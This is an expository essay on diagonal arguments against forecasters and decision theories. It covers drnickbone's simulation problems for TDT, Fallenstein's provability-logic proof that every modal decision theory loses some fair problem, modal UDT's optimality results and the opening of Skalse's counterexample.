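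Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, set out in 1964 to describe a forecaster at least as good as any other. The central idea is to average over many forecasters. Give each forecaster i in some pool a positive starting weight w(i), forecast with the weighted average of their probabilities, and shift weight towards those that have done well. Under the logarithmic charge, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction*, the average never pays more than

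log₂(1/w(i))

above what forecaster i pays, on any sequence of any length. A forecaster that starts with a weight of 1/1024 can get at most 10 ahead, however long the data run.

Averaging is a much better way to extend a program than patching M, but it has the same limit. If a program can list the pool and the weights are suitably chosen, the average is computable and has a contrary sequence, on which its loss is at least 1 per step. The program that prints this sequence has zero loss, and its lead over the average grows without bound, so it cannot have been in the pool. Therefore, no program can list all computable forecasters. An average over all of them exists mathematically and learns every computable pattern, but it is not computable.

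Leonid Levin's version of the theory is meant to avoid this problem by also including probability assignments that a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but don't show how close they are. A program can list the assignments in this larger class, and a suitable average over them also belongs to the class. The average at first appears to be both universal and, in this weaker sense, effective.

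Sterkenburg finds the flaw in the step from probabilities to forecasts. A forecast is the probability of the data with the next bit added, divided by the probability of the data alone. Rising estimates of both numbers need not give a rising estimate of the ratio, and he uses Putnam's original construction to prove that the forecasts of Levin's average fall outside the class. One can still approximate them in the limit, using estimates that may rise or fall. But if every forecaster that can be approximated this way is a legitimate competitor, Putnam's construction also works against this larger class, and against every higher level in the standard hierarchy of computability.

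Anyone who forecasts with Levin's average has to stop improving the estimate at some point and announce a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, which has its own contrary sequence. Otherwise, a machine could not carry out the forecasting procedure.

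## Boxes filled by simulating timeless decision theory

Putnam's construction targeted forecasting programs. In May 2012, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, writing as drnickbone, used a similar one against timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes two games in which a predictor simulates a TDT agent before the player arrives. CDT agents leave both games with more money than TDT agents. This was awkward for TDT's supporters, who had argued against CDT partly because it loses money in Newcomb's problem.

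### What counted as a fair test

Under TDT, as Yudkowsky summarizes it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent chooses as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers complain that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky replied in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* by describing beings that really would be biased. One rewards people who carry a certain gene, whatever they choose. Another rewards people who list their options in English and take the alphabetically last one, but gives nothing to anyone who takes the same option for a different reason. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted choice. Yudkowsky adds that people who envy someone only for her choice should not claim to be more rational than she is, since they could make the same choice.

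*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) defines a problem as *decision-determined* if the mechanism that produces the outcome uses nothing about the agent except its choices in that problem. The mechanism may use a choice before the agent makes it, so Newcomb's problem is decision-determined.

Even if people who made the same choice have always had the same outcome, the outcome may depend on more than the choice. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, everyone who took the same vaccine has been ill for the same length of time. But the outcome still depends on genotype, and people with the second genotype would do better to take B.

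Yudkowsky also describes an agent called Gloria, who knows how choices lead to outcomes in any decision-determined problem and picks the choice with the highest expected payoff. No other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion said the hope had been to find a decision theory that does well on every fair test.

### A box filled by a simulated agent

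For contrast, drnickbone begins with an openly unfair case called Discrimination. Box A holds $1,000. Box B is empty if the predictor detects that the player is running TDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000. The player's choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so every sensible player takes both. TDT agents get $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000.

Problem 1 looks much more like Newcomb's problem. The predictor announces that, before the player came in, it simulated an agent running TDT facing this same problem. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left box B empty if the agent took both.

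| | Simulated TDT agent took box B alone | Simulated TDT agent took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A TDT player reasons that the simulated agent runs the same computation on the same announcement, so their choices must match. Taking one box therefore brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000, so the TDT player takes one box.

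Every other player finds box B full. A CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to work this out and leaves with $1,001,000. An EDT agent can work out what the simulated agent did. Its own choice then gives it no evidence about what is in box B, so it takes both boxes too.

The gap can be almost $1 million. If box A holds $999,999, a TDT agent still takes only box B and gets $1,000,000, while the others take both boxes and get $1,999,999. If box A holds more than $1,000,000, the TDT agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty and everyone gets the same amount.

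In this game, the TDT agent loses when judged by its act, because it could also have taken box A, and when compared with other agents. It does not lose when judged by its policy, because a policy of taking both boxes would have left box B empty and earned it only $1,000. In form B, by contrast, the simulated program earns nothing no matter what it returns.

The TDT agent's defenders can say that it envies the CDT agent only for not being the program that the predictor simulated. It does not envy the CDT agent's choice, since the same choice would have cost it $999,000. But this is very close to James Joyce's defence of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky quotes to reject. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, wishes she were the type of person who refuses the $1,000, and explains that she wants that person's options but does not endorse her choice. The two cases differ because Rachel could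 have had the full box by being predictably disposed to take one box, for whatever reason. No disposition would have given the TDT agent $1,001,000, unless the agent stopped being the program that the predictor simulated.

### Is the problem well defined?

Several people doubted whether the predictor could truthfully make its announcement. The simulated agent also hears the announcement, which says that a simulation has already taken place. If the predictor never lies, even to simulated agents, there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end.

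A small change to the wording removes this regress. The predictor can tell every agent, real or simulated, that it may be a simulation, and then describe in the third person what each participant does. It can leave the simulated boxes empty, because it needs only the simulated agent's choice. Nobody tells the agent its own output in advance, so the simulation finishes if the agent's program does.

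Another proposed way around the problem was to count the simulated agent's winnings. If the predictor pays the simulated agent the million as well, it and the real TDT agent collect $2,000,000 between them, more than the CDT agent's $1,001,000. But the predictor can end the simulation as soon as the simulated agent chooses, without paying it.

A more serious difficulty was that TDT had no complete formal definition. One contributor compared the problem to Gödel's work, where one has to construct a way for a proof system to refer to itself rather than assume that it can. Another replied that anyone who supplied a program for the agent would get one for the predictor and the boxes. Others pointed to formal versions of UDT with proofs that the programs halt. Problem 1 is as precise as form B if a definite program replaces "an agent running TDT". Otherwise, the analysis depends on what people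 expect a TDT agent to do.

### Ten boxes and the limits of randomising

In Problem 2, exactly one of ten numbered boxes holds $1,000,000. A player who takes more than one box gets nothing. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, the predictor chose the one with the lowest number.

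Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities with which the TDT agent takes each box. The money is in the box with the smallest probability, so the agent's chance of winning is

min(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀)

Ten numbers that add up to 1 cannot all be greater than 1/10, so this chance is at most 10 per cent. The agent reaches 10 per cent only by choosing every box with equal probability. The boxes then tie and the money goes into box 1. A CDT or EDT agent who follows this reasoning takes box 1 and wins for certain, while the TDT agent wins $100,000 on average. With n boxes, the TDT agent's best chance is 1/n, and the CDT and EDT agents still win every time.

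Another contributor proposed a simpler game, form A with a prize of $100, in which randomising works much better. A player with an unpredictable coin wins half the time, and nobody can do better.

The TDT agent in Problem 2 also has a coin that the predictor cannot foresee, and it benefits from using it, because it would never win if it always took the same box. But the predictor places the money according to the agent's probabilities, not the result of any particular toss. Another agent can calculate those probabilities and use the rule for ties to work out exactly which box to open. Likewise, in form B, choosing a button at random would close the gap between D and its rivals only if the environment responded to a single simulated choice rather than to D's probabilities.

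The gap therefore depends on the rule for ties. If the TDT agent chose each box with equal probability and the predictor broke ties at random, or by a clock that no player can see, every player would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the money. Much the same happens if the predictor can estimate the agent's probabilities only by counting its choices over a limited number of runs. Chance then decides which box is chosen least often, and other agents cannot work out where the money is.

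In reply to this last suggestion, drnickbone proposed that the predictor could analyse the agent's program and prove that the probabilities are equal. This may be hard if the program draws more random bits depending on the earlier ones. Alternatively, the predictor could treat the boxes as tied if their frequencies did not differ significantly after a billion runs. The TDT agent might then do very slightly better than 10 per cent, for example by favouring box 1 by too little for the predictor to notice, so that the money would still be in box 1.

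The other agents also need exact information about the simulated program to be sure of winning. Suppose the program takes box 7 with probability 9.999 per cent and spreads the difference over the other boxes. The money is then in box 7, and a CDT agent that assumed every box was equally likely to be chosen finds box 1 empty. The TDT agent loses almost nothing by choosing this way. A rival that can read the program still wins every time, but one that knows only that the program implements TDT may not.

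A similar proposal was to give each TDT agent a random bit when it is built, which determines whether it always takes box 1 or always takes box 2. The predictor puts the money in the box that the simulated agent does not take. A TDT player therefore wins if its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. A CDT agent that does not know the simulated agent's bit also has only an even chance of winning.

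This works only if the predictor keeps secret which box the simulated agent favours. If it reveals the simulated agent's program, an agent with exactly that program does best to go back to randomising. The proposal also fails if the simulation starts before the agent has received its bit. The simulated agent then chooses boxes 1 and 2 half the time each, boxes 3 to 10 tie at zero, and the predictor puts the money in box 3. Any agent that works this out will take box 3, unless it is a TDT agent, which never does.

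### Does the problem single out TDT?

The first reply in the discussion objected that the rules of Problem 1 covertly refer to TDT. Anyone can make a theory look good or bad by mentioning it in the rules. Suppose agents who follow some theory always take the alphabetically first option, and a predictor pays them $1,000 and tortures everyone else. Those agents win, but nobody would adopt their theory for that reason. On this view, the predictor in Problem 1 fills both boxes for everyone except TDT agents and makes TDT agents choose between them.

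In Discrimination, the predictor inspects the player and puts less money in the room for a TDT agent, whereas in Problem 1 it doesn't need to know who is playing because it puts $1,001,000 in the room for every player. Any two players who take the same boxes leave with the same amount. Problem 1 therefore appears to satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, since the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. The simulation runs the same fixed program whoever is playing.

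The accusation is more convincing as a claim about what would have happened if the players had chosen differently. Box B would still be full if a CDT agent switched from two boxes to one, but it would be empty if TDT returned "both boxes". Players who make the same choice get the same payoff, but changing that choice would not have the same effect for all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to whoever is playing, so a change of policy has the same effect for everyone.

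One contributor proposed calling a problem unfair whenever the predictor simulates a particular decision theory rather than the actual player. Problems 1 and 2 would then count as unfair, but Newcomb's problem would not. The same contributor noted that a predictor could run a computation equivalent to TDT without the problem naming TDT. It might simulate agents drawn at random from those it expects to exist. If most of them ran TDT, the game would favour agents that don't, much as Problem 1 does.

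Gloria shows how little the definition guarantees when the predictor runs a fixed program. Suppose the predictor in Problem 1 simulates her instead of a TDT agent. Whatever the simulated Gloria did, taking both boxes pays a player $1,000 more than taking one. Gloria knows this and takes both. The simulated Gloria did too, so box B is empty and Gloria gets $1,000. Nobody outperforms her in this version, but TDT agents earn $1,000,000 in the version that simulates them. Gloria cannot exist in the corresponding version of Problem 2. If she knew where the money was, she would take that box for certain, and the predictor would have put the money somewhere else.

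### Changing a comment in the code

Suppose now that the predictor reveals the full program it ran. In one reply, the simulated program is called Alice. Another program, Bob, is identical except for a comment, a note that the computer ignores when it runs the program. Each program's comment gives that program's name, and both programs can read their own code.

Alice finds that her code matches the simulated code exactly, so she may be the simulation, and she takes one box. Bob finds a difference and concludes that he is not the simulation. He also knows that Alice took one box after looking at her own code, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

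This is coherent because Alice and Bob can follow the same rule, which is to take one box if the two codes match and both boxes if they do not. They return different answers because their inputs differ. Compared with a pair of TDT agents that ignore the comment and get $1,000,000 each, Bob gains $1,000 and Alice loses nothing.

Some contributors objected that TDT agents should look for computations equivalent to their own rather than exact copies. A TDT agent that differed from the simulated one only in converting every dollar amount to yen should recognise that both are doing the same thing. Whether it may then exploit the difference depends on how one reasons from the assumption that it takes both boxes, and neither TDT nor FDT has a general rule for this.

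The predictor can also withhold the information Bob needs. If it reveals only that the simulated program implements TDT, or only that it drew the program at random from a range of TDT programs, Bob cannot rule out that he is the simulation. He then has to take one box, and the original gap returns.

Even when the trick works, it does not help the exact program that the predictor runs. In the problem that simulates Bob, Alice can take both boxes, so Bob does worse than she does. As *Problematic Problems for TDT* anticipates, every version of TDT has a problem in which the other versions and CDT do better. Adding a special rule for that problem creates a new program, which does worse than the others in a different problem, as happened to M2 in forecasting.

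A TDT agent also can't do better by turning itself into a CDT agent when it hears the announcement. The simulated agent would do the same and take both boxes, leaving $1,000 for the real one.

### The cost of treating near-copies as strangers

drnickbone's other worry about the changed comment was that it could spoil one of TDT's main attractions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players may cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two CDT agents defect. TDT agents playing one round against each other cooperate, because each treats the other's choice as the output of the same computation.

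If Bob regards Alice as a different program because their code differs by a comment, he may have no reason to cooperate with her. TDT agents could end up as CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

The person who invented Alice and Bob answered that the two situations differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program identical to their own except for a comment. If both describe the situation in these terms, they have the same input and return the same answer, so they can both expect to cooperate. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice faced a simulation of exactly her own code, while Bob faces a simulation of somebody else's. One sceptic argued that Bob was contradicting himself by treating the same code as his own in one game and as somebody else's in the other, but eventually accepted the distinction.

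The answer works for this pair if both programs treat the comments as "a difference that does not matter", which its inventor only hoped they would. Real programs may differ in many places, and an agent would have to tell whether those differences could ever make the programs choose differently in the game it is playing. No program can determine this for every pair of programs, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. drnickbone did not know whether the approach would work in general.

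### Other theories in the simulation

The same two games have different results for other theories. If the predictor in Problem 1 simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty and no player can get the million. Every player who takes both boxes gets $1,000, so CDT does no worse than other theories.

Problem 2 is harder for CDT, because a CDT agent cannot settle on a box, just as it cannot settle on a city in Death in Damascus. Unlike in Death in Damascus, randomising equally is not stable either, because the tie puts the money in box 1 and the agent would then prefer that box. No policy is ratifiable, since a ratifiable policy would have to take only the box with the money, and the money is never in a box the agent is certain to take. One contributor concluded that a simple version of CDT would fail to deduce anything and fall back on its programmer's chosen default.

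Another contributor generalised Problem 2 to any theory, XDT. An agent following XDT has at most a 10 per cent chance of finding the money, while an agent following some other theory can find it by simulating the XDT agent, much as R finds the winning button in form B. The contributor took this to show that no decision theory is best. A later proof in provability logic gave a precise version of this claim.

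### A coin decides whom to simulate

A later version of Problem 1 is meant to answer the charge of discrimination by giving CDT and TDT agents the same chance of being simulated. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads or a TDT agent if it lands tails. It fills box B if the simulated agent took only one box. Players do not learn how the coin landed.

The TDT agent takes one box. The simulated CDT agent takes both, so box B is full half the time and the TDT agent averages $500,000. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would always be empty and the agent would get $1,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages

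½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000

CDT earns $1,000 more than TDT, and the TDT agent cannot improve its result by copying CDT. (The contributor who described this version gave CDT's average as $500,500, evidently by mistake.) The contributor concluded that in these problems, one agent's best possible result is simply worse than another's.

Another contributor objected that CDT is making a mistake but loses less from it than TDT does. The averages for an agent following either theory depend on what both theories recommend.

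| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Agent's own theory takes both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, an agent earns $499,000 more if its own theory recommends one box. CDT agents earn $499,000 less on average than they would if CDT agreed with TDT. TDT agents earn $500,000 less, because CDT's recommendation empties box B for them half the time. CDT agents earn more than TDT agents only because TDT agents keep the box full the other half of the time.

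A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the agent chooses only an act, and that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever box B holds. This reply assumes that the agent knows it is the real player. As in Neal's version of Newcomb insurance, a CDT agent that might be the simulation and wants the real player to do well has a causal reason to take one box. If s is its probability of being the simulation, taking one box adds s × $1,000,000 to the expected winnings and subtracts (1 − s) × $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever s is more than 1 in 1,001. Both simulated agents would then take one box, and CDT and TDT players would each leave with $1,000,000.

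## A proof in provability logic that every decision theory fails somewhere

The lack of a complete formal definition of TDT hampered the arguments about it on LessWrong. In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein, who also worked on *Reflective Oracles*, defined "decision theory" and "decision problem" in provability logic and proved a version of drnickbone's claim. (The copy on LessWrong is dated January 2015.) For every decision theory of the kind Fallenstein defined, there is a fair problem in which that theory gets the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best. A companion theorem shows that, for any single fair problem, a version of UDT gets the best available outcome if it has the right extra axioms.

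### Proving what a program does without running it

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "this program returns left" and "PA proves that this program returns left". Provability logic is a shorthand for the second kind of statement. It adds the symbol □ to propositional logic, where □φ means "PA proves φ". *A primer on provability logic* describes the usual system, called GL after Gödel and Löb. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form, so logicians can use short formulas to study what PA proves about its own proofs.

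Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. Everything below assumes that PA proves only truths, so ¬□⊥ is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove ¬□⊥. By Löb's theorem, which is more general, if PA proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then PA proves φ.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this logic to avoid the regress that arises when two programs run each other. Its FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. By definition, □B → A and □A → B. PA can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Each program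 finds that proof and cooperates without running the other.

### Universes, agents, problems and theories

Fallenstein's four definitions all use lists of formulas. In each list, GL must prove that exactly one formula is true.

| Term | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modal universe | U1, …, Un | Uj says that the outcome is at the j-th best level |
| Modal agent | A1, …, Am | Ai says that the agent takes act i |
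| Modal decision problem | P1(a), …, Pn(a) | A universe with a blank, a, for the agent's act |
| Modal decision theory | T1(u), …, Tm(u) | An agent with a blank, u, for the universe, where u appears only inside boxes |

To write Newcomb's problem in this notation, let act 1 be taking one box and act 2 be taking both, and suppose that the predictor runs the agent's program. The prediction then always matches the act, so the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 after act 1 and $1,000 after act 2. With these two outcomes ranked from best to worst, P1(a) is a1 and P2(a) is a2. In Form A, the better outcome requires the agent's act to differ from itself, so P1(a) is a contradiction and P2(a) is always true.

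The rule about boxes applies only to the theory. A universe program may run the agent, so P can contain a outside any box. If the agent also ran the universe, the regress would return, so the agent has to reason about the universe's source code instead. It may therefore act on "it is provable that act 1 leads to the best outcome", but it may not check directly whether the best outcome occurs. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate such an agent program into formulas. The program needs an oracle that tells it whether a proof exists, because an ordinary search would never end if there were no proof.

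A modal decision theory specifies an act for every universe, so it is a definite procedure, like D in form B. It differs from a general rule such as CDT, which leaves some questions to the programmer. Fallenstein's theorem covers every modal decision theory, whichever general theory its author had in mind.

### Why every pairing has one outcome

When we apply a decision theory to a problem, the agent's act depends on the universe and the outcome depends on the agent's act. Definitions that refer to each other in this way can have no solution or more than one. For example, no statement p satisfies "p if and only if not p", and every statement satisfies "p if and only if p".

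The fixed-point theorem for GL rules out both troubles when the self-reference is inside boxes. Suppose that F(p) is a formula in which p appears only inside boxes. Then there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, such that GL proves

H ↔ F(H)

and GL proves any two such formulas equivalent. For example, the solution to "p if and only if p is not provable" is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The solution to "p if and only if p is provable" is simply a truth, by Löb's theorem.

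To pair a theory T with a problem P, one puts P into T's blank, which gives T(P(a)). Since T keeps everything about the universe inside boxes, every a is now inside a box too. The theorem then supplies an agent A with

A ↔ T(P(A))

which says that A takes act i exactly when T recommends act i in the universe containing A. The outcome is P(A). Every theory therefore takes exactly one act, and gets exactly one level of outcome, in every problem. A program can compute the solution, although the general task of deciding what GL proves is hard for long formulas.

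cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, gives some small examples. (cousin_it is Vladimir Slepnev. His post carries a later date than Fallenstein's proof, but the proof builds on it, and Fallenstein sketched the definitions in a comment on it.) Let an agent act if and only if it can prove that acting implies some desired outcome O:

A ↔ □(A → O)

If O is A itself, the solution is that the agent acts, so O is true. If O is "the agent does not act", the solution is □⊥, which is false, so the agent does not act and O is again true. The agent fails only when O is a contradiction, which no act could bring about. The act does not have to cause the outcome in the ordinary sense, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4.

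### Provable extensionality

A fair problem, as drnickbone and others understood it, rewards agents only for what they do. Fallenstein's formal version calls a problem *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a ↔ b means that two agents take the same act, and P(a) ↔ P(b) means that they get the same level of outcome. Any problem in which a appears only outside boxes meets this condition automatically, because the outcome is then a plain truth-function of the act.

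A predictor that looks for proofs instead of running the agent can violate the condition. Suppose an agent gets the best outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes act 1. One agent always takes act 1. Another takes act 1 if PA is consistent and act 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so both take act 1, but PA proves this only about the first agent. The second agent therefore gets a worse outcome for the same choice because of how its program reaches that choice.

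### Building the "evil" problem

Fallenstein's "evil" problem is form B in this notation. Its rule compares the player's act a with some other act b:

F1(a, b) = "a and b are different acts"

F2(a, b) = "a and b are the same act"

Any further levels of outcome never occur. The act b should be what theory T does in this very problem, and the fixed-point theorem makes that possible. It gives an act B with

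B ↔ T(F(B, B))

The evil problem for T is then P(a) = F(a, B). A player who matches B gets the second-best outcome, and a player who differs from B gets the best.

The theorem states that for every modal decision theory T with at least two acts and two levels of outcome, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets the second-best outcome and another modal decision theory gets the best. The proof has to establish that B really is T's act in the finished problem. By definition, P(B) is F(B, B), so the equation for B says

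B ↔ T(P(B))

This equation defines T's act in P, and its solution is unique. T therefore does B, matches itself, and gets the second-best outcome.

The problem is also fair in the required sense, because the player's act a appears only outside boxes. B may contain boxes, but it does not contain a.

One winning rival, the *reverser*, takes act 2 if B is act 1, and act 1 otherwise. Its definition never refers to the universe, so it satisfies the rule about boxes, and GL proves that its act differs from B. The reverser serves as R in form B.

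The proof does not show how large the loss is, because its definitions only rank outcomes. The gap between the best and second-best outcomes could be a cent or a million dollars.

### Modal UDT in its own evil problem

The theory that Fallenstein studied most closely is *modal UDT*, adapted from Slepnev's. It searches for proofs in the following order:

```
for each level of outcome, best first:
    for each act, in order:
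        if PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome":
            take this act
if no proof turned up: take act 1
```

In the evil problem for modal UDT with two acts and two levels of outcome, PA can prove that UDT and the simulated UDT take the same act, and therefore that UDT gets the second-best outcome. UDT then goes through the possible proofs in turn.

1. "If I take act 1, I get the best outcome." PA knows that UDT doesn't get the best outcome, so it could prove this only by proving that UDT does not take act 1. (An "if" statement with a false first half is true.) But if such a proof existed, UDT would find it and take act 1, and PA would have proved something false. There is no such proof.
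2. "If I take act 2, I get the best outcome." By the same reasoning, PA could prove this only by proving that UDT does not take act 2. UDT would then take act 2, so there is no proof of this either.
3. "If I take act 1, I get the second-best outcome." PA proves this, and UDT takes act 1.

Act 2 therefore holds the best outcome, but UDT's proof search cannot establish this. If PA could prove that UDT takes act 1, it would also prove that UDT does not take act 2, and the search would have stopped at the second step with the opposite choice.

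One can work out exactly which truth PA is missing. For this problem, the fixed-point equation makes "UDT takes act 1" equivalent to

¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥

In words, if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that it is inconsistent. This is true because PA proves only truths, but PA cannot prove it. Its contrapositive is □□⊥ → □⊥, which has the form □φ → φ, where φ is □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that only if it proved its own inconsistency.

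Two rivals beat UDT here. The constant rival always takes act 2, and PA can prove that it does, but not that it gets the best outcome. The other rival is the reverser. PA can prove that it gets the best outcome, but not which act it takes.

### The right axioms for any one problem

With one more axiom, UDT would choose the best act. Let φ be the true statement that act 1 yields the second-best outcome and act 2 the best. Suppose UDT searches for proofs from PA and φ together, while the environment still simulates UDT with PA alone. UDT can then prove that act 2 gives the best outcome. If it proved the same of act 1, it would take act 1 and get only the second-best outcome, so it would have proved something false, which is impossible from true axioms. It therefore takes act 2.

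Fallenstein's companion theorem generalises this. For every provably extensional problem, there is a finite set of true axioms with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent can get. In such a problem, each act leads to one outcome, whichever agent takes it. The proof adds the outcome of each act to PA as axioms. UDT can then prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, it has proved that another act leads to an outcome at least as good, and it gets that outcome by taking the act, because its axioms are true.

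The theorem that an agent given the payoff table picks the best row is not trivial, even though Yudkowsky's Gloria does the same by definition. An agent that reasons about its own acts by proof can go wrong even when it has the table, because any act that it provably doesn't take implies every outcome, including very good ones. cousin_it designed the search so that these spurious implications would do no harm. Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that the agent may still prove some of them, but only when it gets the best possible outcome anyway.

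The extra axioms don't need to mention the problem either. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that one sufficiently strong statement of consistency is enough. Barasz and colleagues describe the relevant series of systems, in which PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Any formula of GL without blanks can be proved or disproved in some system in this series, and the entries in a payoff table are formulas of this kind. In the evil problem above, PA+2 proves that UDT with PA takes act 1.

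### Why the two theorems agree

The theorems differ in the order of "for each" and "some".

- For each set of true axioms, there is some fair problem in which UDT with those axioms misses the best outcome.
- For each fair problem, there is some set of true axioms with which UDT gets the best outcome.

UDT with PA fails in its own evil problem, where UDT with PA+2 wins. UDT with PA+2 fails in the evil problem built for it, where UDT with PA+4 wins. This series has no end, just as there is no largest whole number. Even adding all the consistency axioms at once does not end it, because the three-step search argument works for any list of true axioms that a program can generate, provided the environment simulates the version of UDT that uses that list. The same limit prevents M∞ from learning every sequence.

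The companion theorem covers only fair problems and does not hold for some simple unfair ones. For example, one environment gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes act 1, and another does so if and only if PA proves that it takes act 2. An agent that always takes act 1 wins in the first, and one that always takes act 2 wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

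To see why, suppose that PA were inconsistent. Then every statement would be provable and every boxed statement true. A modal theory's act depends on its environment only through boxed statements, so the theory would take the same act in both environments. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the theory takes act 1 in the first environment and act 2 in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Modal UDT tries act 1 first, so it would take act 1 if everything were provable. PA therefore cannot prove that modal UDT takes act 2, and modal UDT loses in the second environment whatever true axioms it has.

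Real programs do not have oracles for provability. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had proved a version of the companion theorem for UDT with a limit on the length of its proofs, but had not published it when Fallenstein wrote about the modal version. Barasz and colleagues note that Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length, which can be used to turn their logical agents into programs that halt.

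### Does the winner just compute for longer?

One commenter on Fallenstein's proof doubted that the evil problem revealed a fault in UDT, arguing that the winner does better only because it knows something that UDT doesn't. The winner has to work out what UDT does and then think a little more, so its success is no more surprising than an agent that thinks for eleven years beating one that thinks for ten. The commenter proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT only has to do as well as a competitor in a fair problem when UDT is told the competitor's output. UDT meets that standard because an agent that knows the winning answer can give it too.

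This fits the reverser, which has to work out what UDT does before it can choose. It fits the constant rival less well, because that rival does no reasoning. But both the constant rival and the one-line rival in form B were given the right answer by their authors, and UDT doesn't have that answer.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a precise form of the weaker standard. Let X be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. If UDT's axioms are true and prove both which act X takes in P and what outcome X gets, then UDT does at least as well as X in P. A proof of the act alone is not enough. PA proves that the constant rival takes act 2, but UDT with PA still loses because PA does not prove that act 2 leads to a good outcome. If UDT's axioms also proved the rival's outcome, UDT would take act 2 as well.

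The same commenter then found a case in which telling UDT the competitor's act does not help. It resembles the first of drnickbone's problems. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and box B is full with the probability that a UDT agent takes only one box *after being told* that the CDT agent takes two. If the informed UDT agent takes both boxes as well, it empties box B. It does better to take one box and get $1,000,000, while the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. (The commenter had also wondered whether such problems need a sudden jump in the payoffs when UDT's choice changes. This one does not, because the chance that box B is full rises smoothly with UDT's chance of taking one box.)

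A version of this case with a deterministic UDT agent does not contradict the theorem, because the agent knows only the CDT agent's act. Suppose its axioms also proved that the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. They would then prove that box B is full, and so that the informed UDT agent takes one box. This would imply "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000", because its "if" clause would be provably false. UDT would find this proof, take both boxes and leave box B empty, so its axioms would have proved a falsehood. The simulated agent's axioms therefore cannot prove the CDT agent's payoff if they are true. A different version of UDT, whose axioms show that the simulated version takes one box, can take both boxes and match the CDT agent's payoff.

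### Which loss remains

UDT loses on its evil problem when judged by its act and when compared with other agents, just as D loses on form B. It does not lose when judged by its policy, if we suppose that UDT itself had returned act 2. Fallenstein later made the same distinction between replacing the agent with a different one and supposing that the same agent had acted differently.

Modal UDT can also choose the wrong act in a problem that doesn't simulate any other agent. Suppose that act 2 always gives the middle of three outcomes. Act 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take act 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that simply takes act 1 gets the best outcome, but UDT with PA takes act 2. PA can prove that if UDT takes act 1, then PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that UDT does not take act 1. UDT therefore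 finds a proof that act 1 leads to the worst outcome and avoids it, although taking act 1 would in fact have given it the best. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent fixes this mistake, and UDT then takes act 1. In the evil problem, new axioms help only while the environment keeps simulating the version of UDT that lacks them.

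## Skalse's two boxes: do all agents face the same problem?

Fallenstein's theorem covers decision theories expressible in provability logic, each of which picks exactly one act. The theories that philosophers defend may permit several acts in the same problem, and their advice may depend on the agent's beliefs. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for tailoring a problem against any such theory, called XDT in the paper. Skalse uses it to challenge the idea that some theory leaves its followers at least as well off as any other agent in every fair problem.

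The player may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The player knows this rule.

### What XDT might permit

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one act in every problem. That leaves three possibilities, and in each a rival theory, YDT, does better or at least risks less.

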